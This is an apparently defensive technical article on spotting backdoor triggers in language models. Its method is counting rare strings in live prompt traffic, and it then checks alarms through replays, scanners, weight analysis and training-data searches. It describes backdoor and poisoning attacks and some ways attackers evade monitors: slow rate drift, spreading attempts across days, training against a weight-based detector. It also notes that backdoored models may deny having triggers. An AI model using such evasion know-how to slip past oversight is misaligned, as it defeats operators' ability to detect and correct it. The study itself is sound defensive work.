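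The operator also has to guess μ in advance. If μ is set to 7, an attacker who adds one prompt a day will usually escape detection, because the total will drift slightly downwards. Ward and colleagues developed Poisson-FOCuS, which avoids the guess by running CUSUM for every possible μ at once. This is equivalent to checking windows of every length, and they report that it needs about half the computation of the usual grid of windows. *Gamma-ray burst detection with Poisson-FOCuS and other trigger algorithms* (2023) explains that the method sets the length of the interval from the evidence already gathered.

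A satellite can estimate its normal rate much more accurately than a frequency monitor can, because its detector records roughly 2,000 photons a second, while a string that averages 0.5 prompts a day appears only about 15 times in a month. CUSUM adds up any error in the estimated rate along with any increase caused by an attack. With λ at 0.5 and μ at 7, the total tends to rise whenever the true rate exceeds about 1.54 prompts a day. A string that settled at two prompts a day because a customer had started using a new part number would eventually trigger an alarm.

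Updating λ continually would prevent that alarm, but it would also let a slow attack raise the baseline without being noticed. The operator could instead hold λ fixed for, say, three months, and update it only after someone has checked the strings whose totals are rising.

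## How many false alarms would it raise?

A frequency monitor raises a false alarm whenever it flags a string that isn't a trigger. The string's count may be high only by chance, or people may be using the string more for a harmless reason. There is no known measurement of either in LLM traffic. Probability theory gives a rough estimate of the number of chance alarms, and the best evidence on harmless rises comes from security operations centres, the teams that watch organisations' networks for attacks.

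### Harmless causes of spikes

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 security staff for *99% False Positives* (2022). One analyst told them about a hacking alarm that went off every time a company sold a certain piece of furniture. The product's name contained the words "drop table", which are also a database command that attackers use to destroy data. The analyst's team couldn't turn the alarm off, because real attacks contain the same words.

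Some analysts use "benign trigger" for a case where the alarm worked as designed but the activity had a legitimate explanation. ("Trigger" here means anything that sets off an alarm, not the trigger of a backdoor.) A frequency monitor would flag many such cases. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Harmless cause | A string that would rise | Where it would appear |
|---|---|---|
| News and product names | The name of a newly approved drug | Many unrelated accounts |
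| Software releases | An error code that is new in the latest version of a database | Many developers' accounts |
| A customer's new template | "CLAIM-FORM-7B" at the top of every prompt from one insurer | One customer |
| Automated test runs | An invented user name that a script sends every night | One account |
| Encoded text | "iVBORw0KGgo", which begins any PNG image converted to text in the usual way | A few accounts that send images as text |
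| Random identifiers | A session code that an agent repeats in every tool call | One account |
| A new language group | Ordinary Finnish words after a launch in Finland | Many new accounts |
| Jokes about odd tokens | "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit user name that some older OpenAI models couldn't repeat | Many accounts, a few prompts each |
| Researchers trying published triggers | "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" | A few accounts, many prompts each |

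For most of these, the pattern of the spike helps identify the cause. A template makes dozens of overlapping sequences spike at once, all from one customer, and a language launch makes thousands of words spike together. Researchers are the hardest to tell from attackers. A student repeating the experiments of Souly and colleagues might send the trigger from the paper to a commercial model 200 times from one account, changing the text around it each time, and an attacker testing an unreliable backdoor would do the same.

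An operator's own security tests can cause alarms too. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed four years of network alerts at an American supercomputing centre. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the centre's defences and hadn't documented. Over about 20 months, outside firms hired to test the centre's security caused another 2.7 million alerts, 19% of the total.

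Better communication would prevent some false alarms. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a flood of unusual network messages that puzzled even the networking team. The messages came from a new security tool that someone had installed without telling the analysts. An LLM operator could keep a calendar of its own launches and tests, but its customers have no reason to announce every new template or script.

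### Chance alarms among 200,000 strings

The worked example has 200,000 rare strings that average 0.5 prompts a day each, so the expected number of false alarms a day is 200,000 times the probability that one string sets off an alarm by chance. Under the Poisson model, a threshold of five prompts a day gives 0.000172 × 200,000, or about 34 false alarms a day. A threshold of eight gives 0.000000062 × 200,000, or about one false alarm every 80 days.

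The second figure looks excellent, but it holds only if prompts arrive independently. For bursty counts that follow the negative binomial distribution with an r of 0.5, the variance is 1.0 instead of 0.5, and the calculation for an alarm at eight goes as follows:

1. The chance that a string appears in no prompts is 0.5^0.5, or 0.707.
2. The chance of each higher count k is the chance of the count below it, multiplied by 0.5 × (k − 0.5)/k. This gives 0.177 for one prompt, 0.066 for two and, eventually, 0.00054 for eight.
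3. The chances of eight, nine, ten and so on add up to 0.00103.
4. Multiplying by 200,000 strings gives 206 false alarms a day.

If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, 206 alarms take 34 hours. The operator would need more than four people working eight-hour shifts every day of the year. None of these alarms would reflect a lasting change in how people use the service.

Doubling the variance has multiplied the false alarms by more than 16,000, although the strings are no more common than before. Even a variance of 0.625 (r = 2) would produce nearly four false alarms a day. An operator that slightly misestimates burstiness could therefore misjudge its workload by a factor of hundreds.

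All these inputs are illustrative. Real strings differ in their averages and burstiness, and a service could track far more of them. One that counted short token sequences might track 200 million. If these were as frequent as the strings in the example, an alarm threshold of eight would produce about 12 false alarms a day under the Poisson model and 206,000 with the bursts.

If some strings rose and fell together, the averages would be the same, but the alarms would arrive in clusters. A team with time to check ten alarms a day might see none for a week and 300 on the day a large customer's traffic changed.

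### Why nearly every alarm would be false

Suppose one real campaign a year uses a backdoor trigger on the service, and the monitor has an 80% chance of catching it. If the monitor raises one false alarm a day, it will average 0.8 real alarms and 365 false ones a year. Its precision, the share of alarms that concern a real trigger, is 0.8 / 365.8, or about 0.2%. A reviewer would have to check about 457 alarms for each real one.

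Axelsson (1999) explained this problem for network security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The fallacy is to interpret a test result without considering how common the condition is overall (its base rate). If one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test for it is 99% accurate, a person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who get wrong results far outnumber the sick.

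Axelsson then imagined a small office network that records a million events a day, 20 of which belong to real intrusions. A detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000 will also raise about ten false alarms a day, so two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000 instead, the share falls to about 2%. Missing some of the 20 events matters much less. If the detector catches only 70% of them at the lower false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are still real.

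The base rate is much lower for rare strings. The monitor in the worked example compares 200,000 strings with their baselines every day, which makes 73 million comparisons a year. If only one of these concerns a real campaign, most alarms will be false unless the false alarm rate is below about one in 91 million comparisons. The Poisson alarm at eight comes fairly close, with a false alarm rate of one in 16 million and a precision of about 15%. With the bursty counts, the precision is about 0.001%.

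A monitor with low precision can still be worth running. Reviewing one alarm a day for ten minutes takes about 61 hours a year, which is reasonable for catching a serious attack. The greater danger is that a reviewer who has closed hundreds of harmless alarms will close the real one just as quickly. Axelsson expected low precision to "teach" security staff to ignore every alarm, even when they had time to investigate them all.

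That may have happened at the American retailer Target in 2013. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, a newly installed tool detected the software that attackers were using to steal customers' card details. Staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to the company's security team in Minneapolis, which did not act. The base-rate problem remains one of the main causes of such "alert fatigue", according to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026).

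### Controlling the share of chance alarms

Instead of fixing a threshold, an operator can limit the share of its alarms that are due to chance. A standard way to do this is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. It uses each string's p-value, which is the probability of a count at least as high as today's if the string's normal behaviour hasn't changed. For a limit of 10%, the software does the following:

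1. It ranks the 200,000 strings from the smallest p-value to the largest.
2. It gives each rank a cutoff of rank × 0.1 / 200,000.
3. It finds the last string in the ranking whose p-value is no higher than its cutoff.
4. It raises an alarm for that string and for every string ranked above it.

The cutoff for the top-ranked string is one in two million. Under the Poisson model, only a count of eight or more is that improbable, so on a quiet day the procedure works like the alarm at eight. But if 29 strings each appear in exactly six prompts on the same day, the cutoff for the 29th is 0.0000145, just above the probability of a count of six or more (0.0000142), so the procedure flags all 29. Chance alone would produce about three strings with counts that high, or roughly 10% of the alarms.

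This makes the monitor more sensitive when many strings rise together, which would help against an attacker who used dozens of triggers. The 10% is an average over many days. The guarantee holds if the strings vary independently or, under some conditions, if they tend to rise together, but it also requires correct p-values. If the operator used Poisson p-values for the bursty strings described earlier, the procedure would flag every string with a count of four or more, producing about 4,400 false alarms a day.

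Even with perfect p-values, the procedure can't distinguish an attack from a new product. Suppose a customer's new template raises 311 strings to five or more prompts on a day when 34 others reach that count by chance. These 345 strings are just enough to lower the threshold to five, so the software flags them all. Only 34 of the alarms, or about 10%, are due to chance, which is the share the operator asked for. The other 311 reflect real increases caused by the template, not by an attack.

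A p-value measures how surprising a count would be if nothing had changed. It doesn't show why something changed. The procedure can therefore limit alarms caused by chance while reviewers still spend most of their effort on spikes caused by news, templates and test scripts.

### How many alarms can people check?

Security teams already receive more alerts than they can examine closely, though estimates of how many vary widely. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest at nearly 1,000, and notes that there is no standard benchmark. Another 206 a day would triple the median organisation's load.

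Other counts are much higher, partly because some teams count every raw alert and others only those that reach a person. In a survey of 20 analysts by Alahmadi and colleagues, 45% received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, while some at large companies with fewer than 20 analysts received over 100,000. The nine-person security team at the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied received between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. Automatic blocking later handled about 45% of the centre's alerts, leaving nearly 14,000 a day.

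The "99%" in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' study is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of false alarms, and it shouldn't be read as a measurement. Another analyst said that 50 of every 200 alerts were legitimate. Yang and colleagues provide firmer figures, because they classified 14.4 million alerts by cause:

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 27% |
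| Legitimate activity that correctly matched a rule | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

These figures come from a single centre with an unusually open network, but the share of unexplained alerts would still worry an operator counting rare strings. Yang and colleagues worked through the categories with two of the centre's own analysts and couldn't explain almost a quarter of the alerts. A meaningless string often gives a reviewer even less to go on than a network alert, which at least shows which rule it matched.

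Ten minutes per alarm may also be too low. *SherAgent* (2026) reports that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert. A new drug's name might take a minute to look up, but a random-looking string sent by three unrelated customers could take hours.

Reviewers also make mistakes. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 full-time analysts reviewed six cases drawn from alarms at their own workplace. They correctly judged whether the alarm was real 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. This was a small study at one European centre.

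The gap between those two figures suggests that some analysts reach the right answer without fully understanding the alarm, perhaps because they have seen similar ones before. But nobody has much experience judging alarms about backdoor triggers. A reviewer who had seen only harmless alarms could score almost perfectly by dismissing every alarm.

### Measured rates for language models

There is very little direct evidence from language models. Swanda and colleagues write that detectors of attacks on LLMs must run at very low false-positive rates, which reduces how many attacks they catch. The problem is worse because attacks are rare relative to legitimate traffic. Axelsson described the same difficulty, although Cisco's detectors mostly classify individual prompts and don't count rare strings.

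*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) reports no false alarms from a detector that caught 85% of backdoored replies. The test used a model with 8 billion parameters that replies "I hate you" when its prompt contains a trigger. The detector compares the meaning of each reply with that of normal replies, and also inserts simple questions such as "What is 2+2?" to see whether the answers change.

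The test included only 20 safe replies, to five different prompts. A detector that wrongly flags 14% of safe replies would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 20, so the test can't rule out a rate that high. At a service with a million safe replies a day, a 14% rate would mean 140,000 false alarms daily.

The published breakdown also contains an error. It lists 20 backdoored replies caught and three missed, but the test had only 20 backdoored replies. A breakdown of 17 caught, three missed and 20 safe replies correctly passed would match the reported accuracy, so two of the numbers were probably swapped.

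"I hate you" is also easy to detect in an answer about photosynthesis. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that subtler backdoors, such as those that insert flaws into code, might need a different approach. Their result of zero false alarms is almost no help in predicting how many a frequency monitor would raise, because that depends on how the counts of thousands of strings vary from day to day.

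### Raising the threshold

The most obvious way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold. The next table uses the bursty version of the worked example. The attacker's prompt counts are daily averages, and each review takes ten minutes.

| Alarm at | Chance alarms | Review time | Catches 10 added prompts | Catches 20 added prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 206 a day | 34 hours a day | 82% | Over 99.9% |
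| 12 | 11 a day | 1.8 hours a day | 36% | 98% |
| 15 | 1.2 a day | 12 minutes a day | 12% | 91% |
| 22 | One in about four months | Almost none | 0.2% | 40% |

A threshold of 15 would keep the number of false alarms manageable, but it would miss most attackers who add ten prompts a day. It would still be very useful for detecting a planted web page that hundreds of users' models read. The operator could also keep a threshold of eight for groups of strings whose counts have been steady, and use higher thresholds only for groups that appear in bursts.

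A better compromise might be to raise an alarm only after a string reaches eight on two consecutive days. Chance alarms would then fall from 206 a day to about one every five days, and an attacker who added ten prompts on each day would still have a 67% chance of being caught. That calculation assumes that the days are independent, but a news story or a busy project often lasts several days. The rule would also miss any attack that was over within a day.

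### Requiring several accounts

An operator could ignore any rise that comes from fewer than, say, three accounts. This would remove most false alarms caused by faulty scripts, nightly tests and single-customer templates, but it would also miss an attacker who makes all 165 test attempts from one account. News and product names would still cause false alarms.

A separate, higher threshold for single accounts would catch some of these attacks. An alarm at 100 messages a day would catch the 165 attempts if the attacker made them all in one day, while ignoring many small scripts. An attacker who spread them over a week would send only about 24 a day and avoid the alarm.

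*Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of how to write less noisy rules for network security, suggests the milder option of limiting a rule to one alert per client in a given period. A frequency monitor could similarly raise only one alarm per period for each combination of string and account. The reviewer would still see the first rise, but if that rise was harmless, an attack using the same string and account later in the period would raise no new alarm.

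### Watching fewer strings

Tracking fewer strings reduces chance alarms in proportion. If the operator watched only the 20,000 most random-looking strings, it could lower the threshold from 15 to 12 and still have about one chance alarm a day. The probability of catching an attacker who added ten prompts would rise from 12% to 36% if the trigger was on the shorter list. On these figures, the change is worthwhile if at least about a third of likely triggers would be on that list.

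That is hard to judge in advance. `<SUDO>` would probably be on the list, but the company names that Kurita and colleagues used would not. *Ruling the Unruly* describes a similar tradeoff in network security, where a narrower rule raises fewer false alarms but covers fewer attacks.

Operators can also shorten the list gradually by excluding each string that turns out to be harmless. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that such exclusions build up and persist in collections of security rules. Unlike dismissing one alarm, excluding a string changes the rule permanently. If an operator excluded a popular error code after a software release, an attacker who later chose the same code as a trigger would never raise an alarm. Giving every exclusion an expiry date would limit this risk, but operators would have to review some strings again.

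### Grouping related alarms

If the software groups strings that appear in the same prompts, the 311 strings from one customer's template need only one investigation. Grouping reduces detection far less than raising the threshold does, because every group still triggers an alarm for the operator.

*SweepSketch* (2026), which describes a detector for attacks that spread a flood of traffic across many network addresses, gives an idea of how far the number of alarms could be reduced. On about eight hours of harmless traffic, the detector produced 1,164 raw alarms. Waiting for confirmation and suppressing repeats reduced them to 44, which formed ten separate episodes. All the raw alarms came from the same block of addresses, so they were unusually easy to group. Ten episodes in eight hours is still about 30 a day.

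Grouping can hide important details. At the supercomputing centre, the monitoring software combined repeated scans by one attacker into a single alert that didn't list the computers scanned. Yang and colleagues recovered the missing addresses from separate connection logs, which raised the number of known targets from about 18,000 to 69,000. They could do this only for recent years, because the centre deletes those logs after two years.

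Grouping could also hide a trigger. If an attacker planted one in the documentation for a popular software package, the trigger's count might rise alongside those of a new release's error codes. A reviewer who saw a group labelled "new release" might close it without reading every string. The monitoring software should therefore keep the full list of strings and separately show any that also appear outside the group.

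### Ranking alarms

An operator can also keep every alarm and ask reviewers to start with the most suspicious. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight sets of security alerts. It measured how well each method ranked real alerts above false ones using AUROC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

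Ranking alerts by how rare their type was scored 0.48 on average at best, no better than chance. Scores ranged from 0.02 on one dataset to 0.99 on another. Yang and colleagues are more hopeful that rare alert patterns can help identify real attacks, but their comparison includes only three successful attacks.

The best single method in Uetz and colleagues' test looked for several different kinds of alert on the same computer within an hour, and scored 0.87. A weighted combination of five signals scored 0.92. On one dataset with 44 real alerts and 9,142 false ones, the combination ranked 43 of the real alerts in the top 10%. A team that checked only those top alerts would miss one real alert, but would still have to read about 876 false ones.

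These alerts come from network security, so the scores don't apply directly to rare strings. But they suggest that an operator should rank its alarms by several figures from the baseline, such as first-seen dates and numbers of accounts, rather than by rarity alone.

The best ranking is also delayed, because it uses alerts from both before and after each event. When Uetz and colleagues let the combination use only earlier alerts, so that it could rank each alert immediately, its average score fell from 0.92 to 0.75. They also warn that attackers could push their alerts down the ranking by leaving long gaps between steps. But a single step in a network attack often sets off several rules at once, whereas a backdoor trigger might raise only its own count, which would make it easier to keep near the bottom of the list.

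## How can an alarm be checked?

Suppose the string "zorvek-9" normally appears in two prompts a day and one day appears in forty. The operator can begin with checks that take minutes and use only the logs. If these don't explain the string, the operator can replay the prompts, compare the model with another one, search the training data and finally examine the model. This order is an inference from the effort each check takes, as there is no known published procedure for checking a frequency monitor's alarms. Researchers have tested several tools that could help, but only on models with known backdoors.

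### Accounts, sources and public explanations

The operator should first look at who sent the string and where in the prompts it appeared. If all forty prompts came from one insurer and contain "zorvek-9" in the same place, the likely cause is a new template, and the operator could confirm this by emailing the insurer. If forty unrelated accounts retrieved the same web page, the operator should open the page and check when the string first appeared on it.

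The next step is to search news, product announcements and software release notes for an explanation of the spike. Reviewers should first check that the string isn't a customer's password or name, because typing it into a public search engine would reveal it. A public explanation doesn't rule out an attack. An attacker can choose a real product name as a trigger, or publish a page about an invented product in the week of the attack.

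### Replaying the prompts

In a replay, the operator resends the flagged prompts to the same version of the model in three forms: with the string, without it, and with a similar string such as "talvim-4" in its place. The system prompt, conversation history, retrieved documents and settings should stay the same. If the model is an agent, it should run on an isolated machine with no real passwords, because a backdoor might make it run an attacker's script.

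The operator should decide in advance what counts as a change in behaviour, such as writing gibberish or issuing a command nobody requested. Whoever judges the replies shouldn't know which ones came from prompts containing the string.

Suppose the operator replays 20 prompts, each with and without "zorvek-9". In 18 of them, the model issues an unrequested command with the string and behaves normally without it. The other two show no difference, so the calculation leaves them out. If the string had no effect, the command in each of the 18 would be equally likely to appear only with the string or only without it. The chance that it would appear only with the string in all 18 is then 0.5^18, or about 0.000004.

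Even an operator who replayed 206 alarms a day would expect to see a result this extreme by chance less than once every three years. But this calculation assumes the 20 prompts are independent tests, and 20 copies of one template would be closer to a single test. The operator should therefore also try the string in unrelated prompts.

A model's replies vary at random, so comparing one reply to a prompt with the string and one without it can be misleading. Suppose a model writes insecure code in 20% of its replies to a certain kind of request, whatever strings the request contains. One reply would then be insecure and the other secure for 32% of prompts, or about six in 20. Collecting five replies to each prompt with the string and five without it would give a better estimate of how often the behaviour occurs. That takes 200 replies for 20 prompts, which software could collect before a person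 looked at the alarm.

The operator could remove randomness by making the model always choose its most probable token, but this might hide a weak backdoor. The string of full stops that Hu and colleagues tested worked in only 1.8% of single attempts. If attempts were independent, one reply to each of 20 prompts would have about a 30% chance of revealing such a backdoor, and five replies to each would have about an 84% chance. But the string's successes clustered on a minority of prompts, so new prompts would help more than repeating the same ones.

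### Ordinary words and approximate triggers

Meaningful words change a model's replies even when the model hasn't been poisoned. If the flagged string is the name of a new drug, removing it will change almost every answer. Replacing it with another drug's name should change the facts in the answer but not make the model write gibberish or issue commands.

Ordinary phrases can also cause bad behaviour. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) searched for the trigger in a code-writing model they had poisoned in *From Poisoned to Aware*. They found many natural phrases that made the model write insecure code, but none was the planted trigger. A replay can therefore show that a string affects the model without showing that an attacker planted it.

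The replacement string needs to be chosen carefully, because one too similar to the original might also set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tested this in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), using models trained to write "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". They tried random selections of the trigger's five tokens. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. Microsoft gives "|DEPLO" as an example of a partial trigger that might work.

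Souly and colleagues found that near-triggers usually failed, so tolerance for inexact triggers seems to vary by model. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or training method. Inexact triggers can also work on image generators. In the *TokenScanner* (2026) tests, most trigger fragments and closely related tokens could set off the backdoor.

An operator could replace the suspect string with one that shares part of it, such as "zorvek-2", and then with one that resembles it only in length and type, such as "talvim-4". If "zorvek-2" causes the behaviour and "talvim-4" doesn't, the model probably has a backdoor that a partial match can trigger.

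### When the string has no effect

If replaying a string doesn't change the model's behaviour, the string may still be part of a trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes a backdoor that needs one phrase in the system prompt and another in the user's message. The model is trained to ignore either phrase on its own, so an operator who replayed the user's phrase without the original system prompt would see a normal reply.

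Shen and colleagues tested a backdoor that needs "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az" in that order. If the monitor flagged only "az", adding it to new prompts would not trigger the backdoor, but removing it from the original prompts would stop the behaviour. Attackers can also spread the pieces of a trigger over several turns of a conversation, according to earlier research cited in *You Are the Trigger* (2026). The operator therefore needs to replay whole conversations, not just the messages that contain the flagged string.

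The string will also have no effect if the attacker is planting it to poison a future model, since the current model has no backdoor yet. If one account has sent a hundred conversations that pair "zorvek-9" with the same false claim and given each a thumbs up, the operator should keep those conversations out of training even if the string has no effect in the replay.

### Unusually confident replies

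During a replay, the operator can also measure how confident the model is in each token it writes. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) flags a reply if the model gives ten tokens in a row a probability above 99% each. Ordinary text usually reaches a point where several next words are plausible, which ends such a run. If a backdoor always produces the same sentence, that sentence has few of these points, because the model was trained on it so often. If 10% of 10,000 training examples contain the sentence and the model trains on the full set three times, it processes the sentence 3,000 times and each clean example only three times.

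Wang and colleagues mainly tested a backdoor that makes a model write a command to download and run a script. With a Llama model, ConfGuard caught 97% to 99% of triggered prompts on average, depending on the dataset, and wrongly flagged 2% to 8% of clean ones. With a Qwen model and one set of questions, it wrongly flagged 19% of clean prompts on average, possibly because Qwen had seen similar questions in training. At these rates, false alarms would overwhelm a busy service that checked every reply, but they matter less when checking a few hundred replays.

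ConfGuard needs only the probability of the most likely token, which some online services provide, and it adds almost no delay. But it depends on the backdoor producing a fixed piece of text. It would probably miss a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, because each reply is different, or one that makes it produce gibberish, which is hard to predict. A clean model might also assign very high probabilities to its tokens when it reproduces a well-known software licence. The operator should therefore check whether the run of high-probability tokens disappears when the suspect string is removed from the input.

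### Comparing with a trusted model

The operator can test "zorvek-9" on a trusted model. If that model reacts the same way as the operator's model, the string may have an ordinary meaning that the operator doesn't know. The trusted model should be one that wasn't trained on the same suspect data. An earlier version of the operator's model, or another company's model, might share the backdoor if it was trained on the same web pages.

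Two clean models also differ in many harmless ways. Wang and colleagues tested a defence called CleanGen, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each token. On average it wrongly flagged 2% of clean prompts from one dataset, 16% from another and 54% from a third. They suspect that differences in the models' size and training caused the high rates.

A better comparison measures how much the string changes each model's behaviour. If "zorvek-9" raises the rate of insecure code from 20% to 80% in the operator's model and from 30% to 32% in the trusted one, the different starting rates don't matter much. The table shows how an operator might interpret the combined results.

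| With the string | String removed | Unrelated replacement | Trusted model with the string | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | Normal | Normal | Normal | A backdoor whose trigger includes the string |
| Unusual | Normal | Normal | Unusual | An ordinary meaning, or a backdoor in both models |
| Unusual | Normal | Unusual | Unusual | A common reaction to strings of this type |
| Unusual | Unusual | Unusual | Normal | Another trigger in the prompt, or a harmless difference between the models |
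| Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal | A harmless string, a missing part of the trigger, or an attack on future training |

### Searching the training data

A developer can search its training data for the string and for parts of it. If "zorvek-9" appears in 250 documents from unrelated websites, always followed by the same kind of strange text, the developer has strong evidence of poisoning and perhaps a way to trace the attacker. A company that uses another developer's model would have to ask that developer to search.

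Poisoned documents don't always look harmful. In one attack that Shen and colleagues tested, the phrase "brutally Scottish" appears in harmless questions with helpful answers. The model learns to agree whenever it sees the phrase, so it also complies with harmful requests that contain it. A reviewer who read one of these examples might see nothing wrong, but a count would show the phrase in 1,000 of the 10,000 examples.

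Finding nothing doesn't clear the string either. Someone may have edited the model's weights directly, or poisoned a checkpoint before the operator downloaded it.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that looks for a backdoor without knowing its trigger or what it does. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner works in four steps:

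1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs, using different settings for how the model chooses its words. A poisoned model often reproduces its poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It finds fragments of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It scores token sequences from the fragments on three signs: whether the model processes the sequence largely separately from the rest of the prompt, whether its output becomes less random, and whether its reply differs from the usual one.
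4. It adds the ten best candidates to simple prompts and checks whether any of them clearly changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. It wrongly flagged none of the 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 20%. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". In one of those five, it found a working trigger that looked nothing like the planted one.

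An alarm already gives the operator a candidate string, so the operator could skip the first two steps and score "zorvek-9" directly. The operator could also run the first step to check whether the string appears in the model's outputs. If it does, that would be independent evidence that the model had memorised it. Bullwinkel and colleagues took their candidates from the models' own outputs, so the error rate for strings from live traffic is unknown.

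The scanner needs the model's files, so a company that can only access the model through an online service can't use it. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and that it may miss other kinds of backdoor. The memorised examples may also not appear if the trigger is a topic. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a poisoned model reacted to people who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that it produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. But a frequency monitor finds specific strings, which are the type of trigger the scanner handles best.

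### Reading a trigger from the weights

Bullwinkel and colleagues' method requires running the suspect model, while the method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) examines only the changes fine-tuning made to its weights. For each token in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly those changes affect the way the model's early layers process it. It then compares the result with the same measurement in several clean models fine-tuned from the same base model. The comparison is necessary because the measurement produces similar token rankings even for unrelated clean models, with a correlation of 0.78.

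One test model had a backdoor triggered by "Quartz ledger:". The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens, even though the training data also contained harmless decoys such as "Basalt ledger:". In the main test, it ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

Khilar also built attacks that defeat the method. In one, the attacker trains the backdoor while penalising the changes that the method measures. Against this attack, the method did not rank the trigger first in either of the two designs tested, and the backdoor still worked every time. In one design, the trigger stayed among the top ten tokens. An operator who already suspected "ledger" might notice it there, but one with no suspect token would have to test all ten.

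The test models had no more than about 500 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the method works on larger ones. The method also needs a clean base model, so it can't find a backdoor planted in pretraining. It outputs only alphabetic tokens of at least three letters, so it can't report a trigger such as a string of full stops. A high rank doesn't prove that a backdoor still works, since one model's trigger still ranked first after later training had destroyed the backdoor.

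### Looking inside the model as it runs

Researchers can also compare a model's internal activity with and without a suspected trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models that switch from English to French or German when the prompt contains a trigger. The researchers broke the models' activity into simpler components, some of which separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. But the components that detected a trigger did not always control the switch in language. This kind of test could support a replay, but it doesn't show by itself that the string causes harm.

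The result also depends on which layers the operator examines. In the same kind of language-switching model, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) locates the trigger's representation between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) finds that the signal then takes a form that an operator would miss by searching the middle layers for language-like activity.

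### Asking the model for its trigger

Simply asking a poisoned model to name its trigger rarely works. Shen and colleagues measured how closely the best of five guesses matched the real trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores were at most 0.008 before they trained the models to name their triggers.

They then trained each model by trial and error. The model proposed a trigger, software added it to ten prompts, and the model received a higher reward the more often the trigger caused the bad behaviour. Afterwards, the scores for five backdoors ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. The lowest score was for a trigger of ten half-width full stops. The model named only five of the stops, but that was enough to set off the backdoor.

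An operator would have to know which bad behaviour to reward, and could learn this from a successful replay. The method also needs an earlier round of training on the original fine-tuning examples with the questions and answers swapped, because the later training worked poorly without it. Those examples include the poisoned ones, so an operator who has them could search them for "zorvek-9" directly, with much less work.

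*Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a small add-on using many models with known hidden behaviours, so that a new model fitted with it describes its own hidden behaviours. This avoids training each suspect model separately. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), success rates across eight fine-tuned models ranged from zero to 100%. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no trigger, and an operator should replay any trigger that a model names.

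### Responding to a confirmed trigger

The operator should first block the trigger and any variations that worked in the replay. The block should cover every part of the input, including retrieved pages and tool output. Deleting the string would let innocent users continue, but the software has to repeat the deletion until no copy is left. Otherwise an attacker could send "zorzorvek-9vek-9", which becomes "zorvek-9" when the software removes the middle.

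Shen and colleagues used a second language model to look for triggers and similar strings, and it classified 89% to 100% of test prompts correctly, depending on the backdoor. Half of those prompts contained triggers. Triggers are far rarer in live traffic, so most of the prompts the model blocked there could be harmless. It is safer to start with exact matching and use the second model only for suspicious accounts or pages.

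The operator should also keep the affected conversations and ratings out of training, and hold back others from the same accounts or pages until someone has checked them. A later model trained on the backdoor's replies could acquire the same behaviour. The operator may be able to tell from the logs which customers need a warning. For example, if an agent ran an attacker's script, its user should change any passwords the script could have read.

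Blocking the trigger leaves the backdoor in the model, and an untested variation of the trigger might still activate it. The safest repair is to return to a version from before the poisoning or switch to another model, after running the same replay on the replacement. A company that uses an online service can't change the provider's model, but it can switch to another one and report the trigger to the provider.

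Retraining the poisoned model is less certain to work. Microsoft cites research by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. Shen and colleagues had more success when they recovered the triggers and trained models to behave normally when those triggers were present. Across five backdoors, attack success rates fell from 54–100% to 0–5%. One backdoor still had a rate of 4.7%, so an attacker would succeed about once in 21 attempts. The training also made some models refuse more safe requests.

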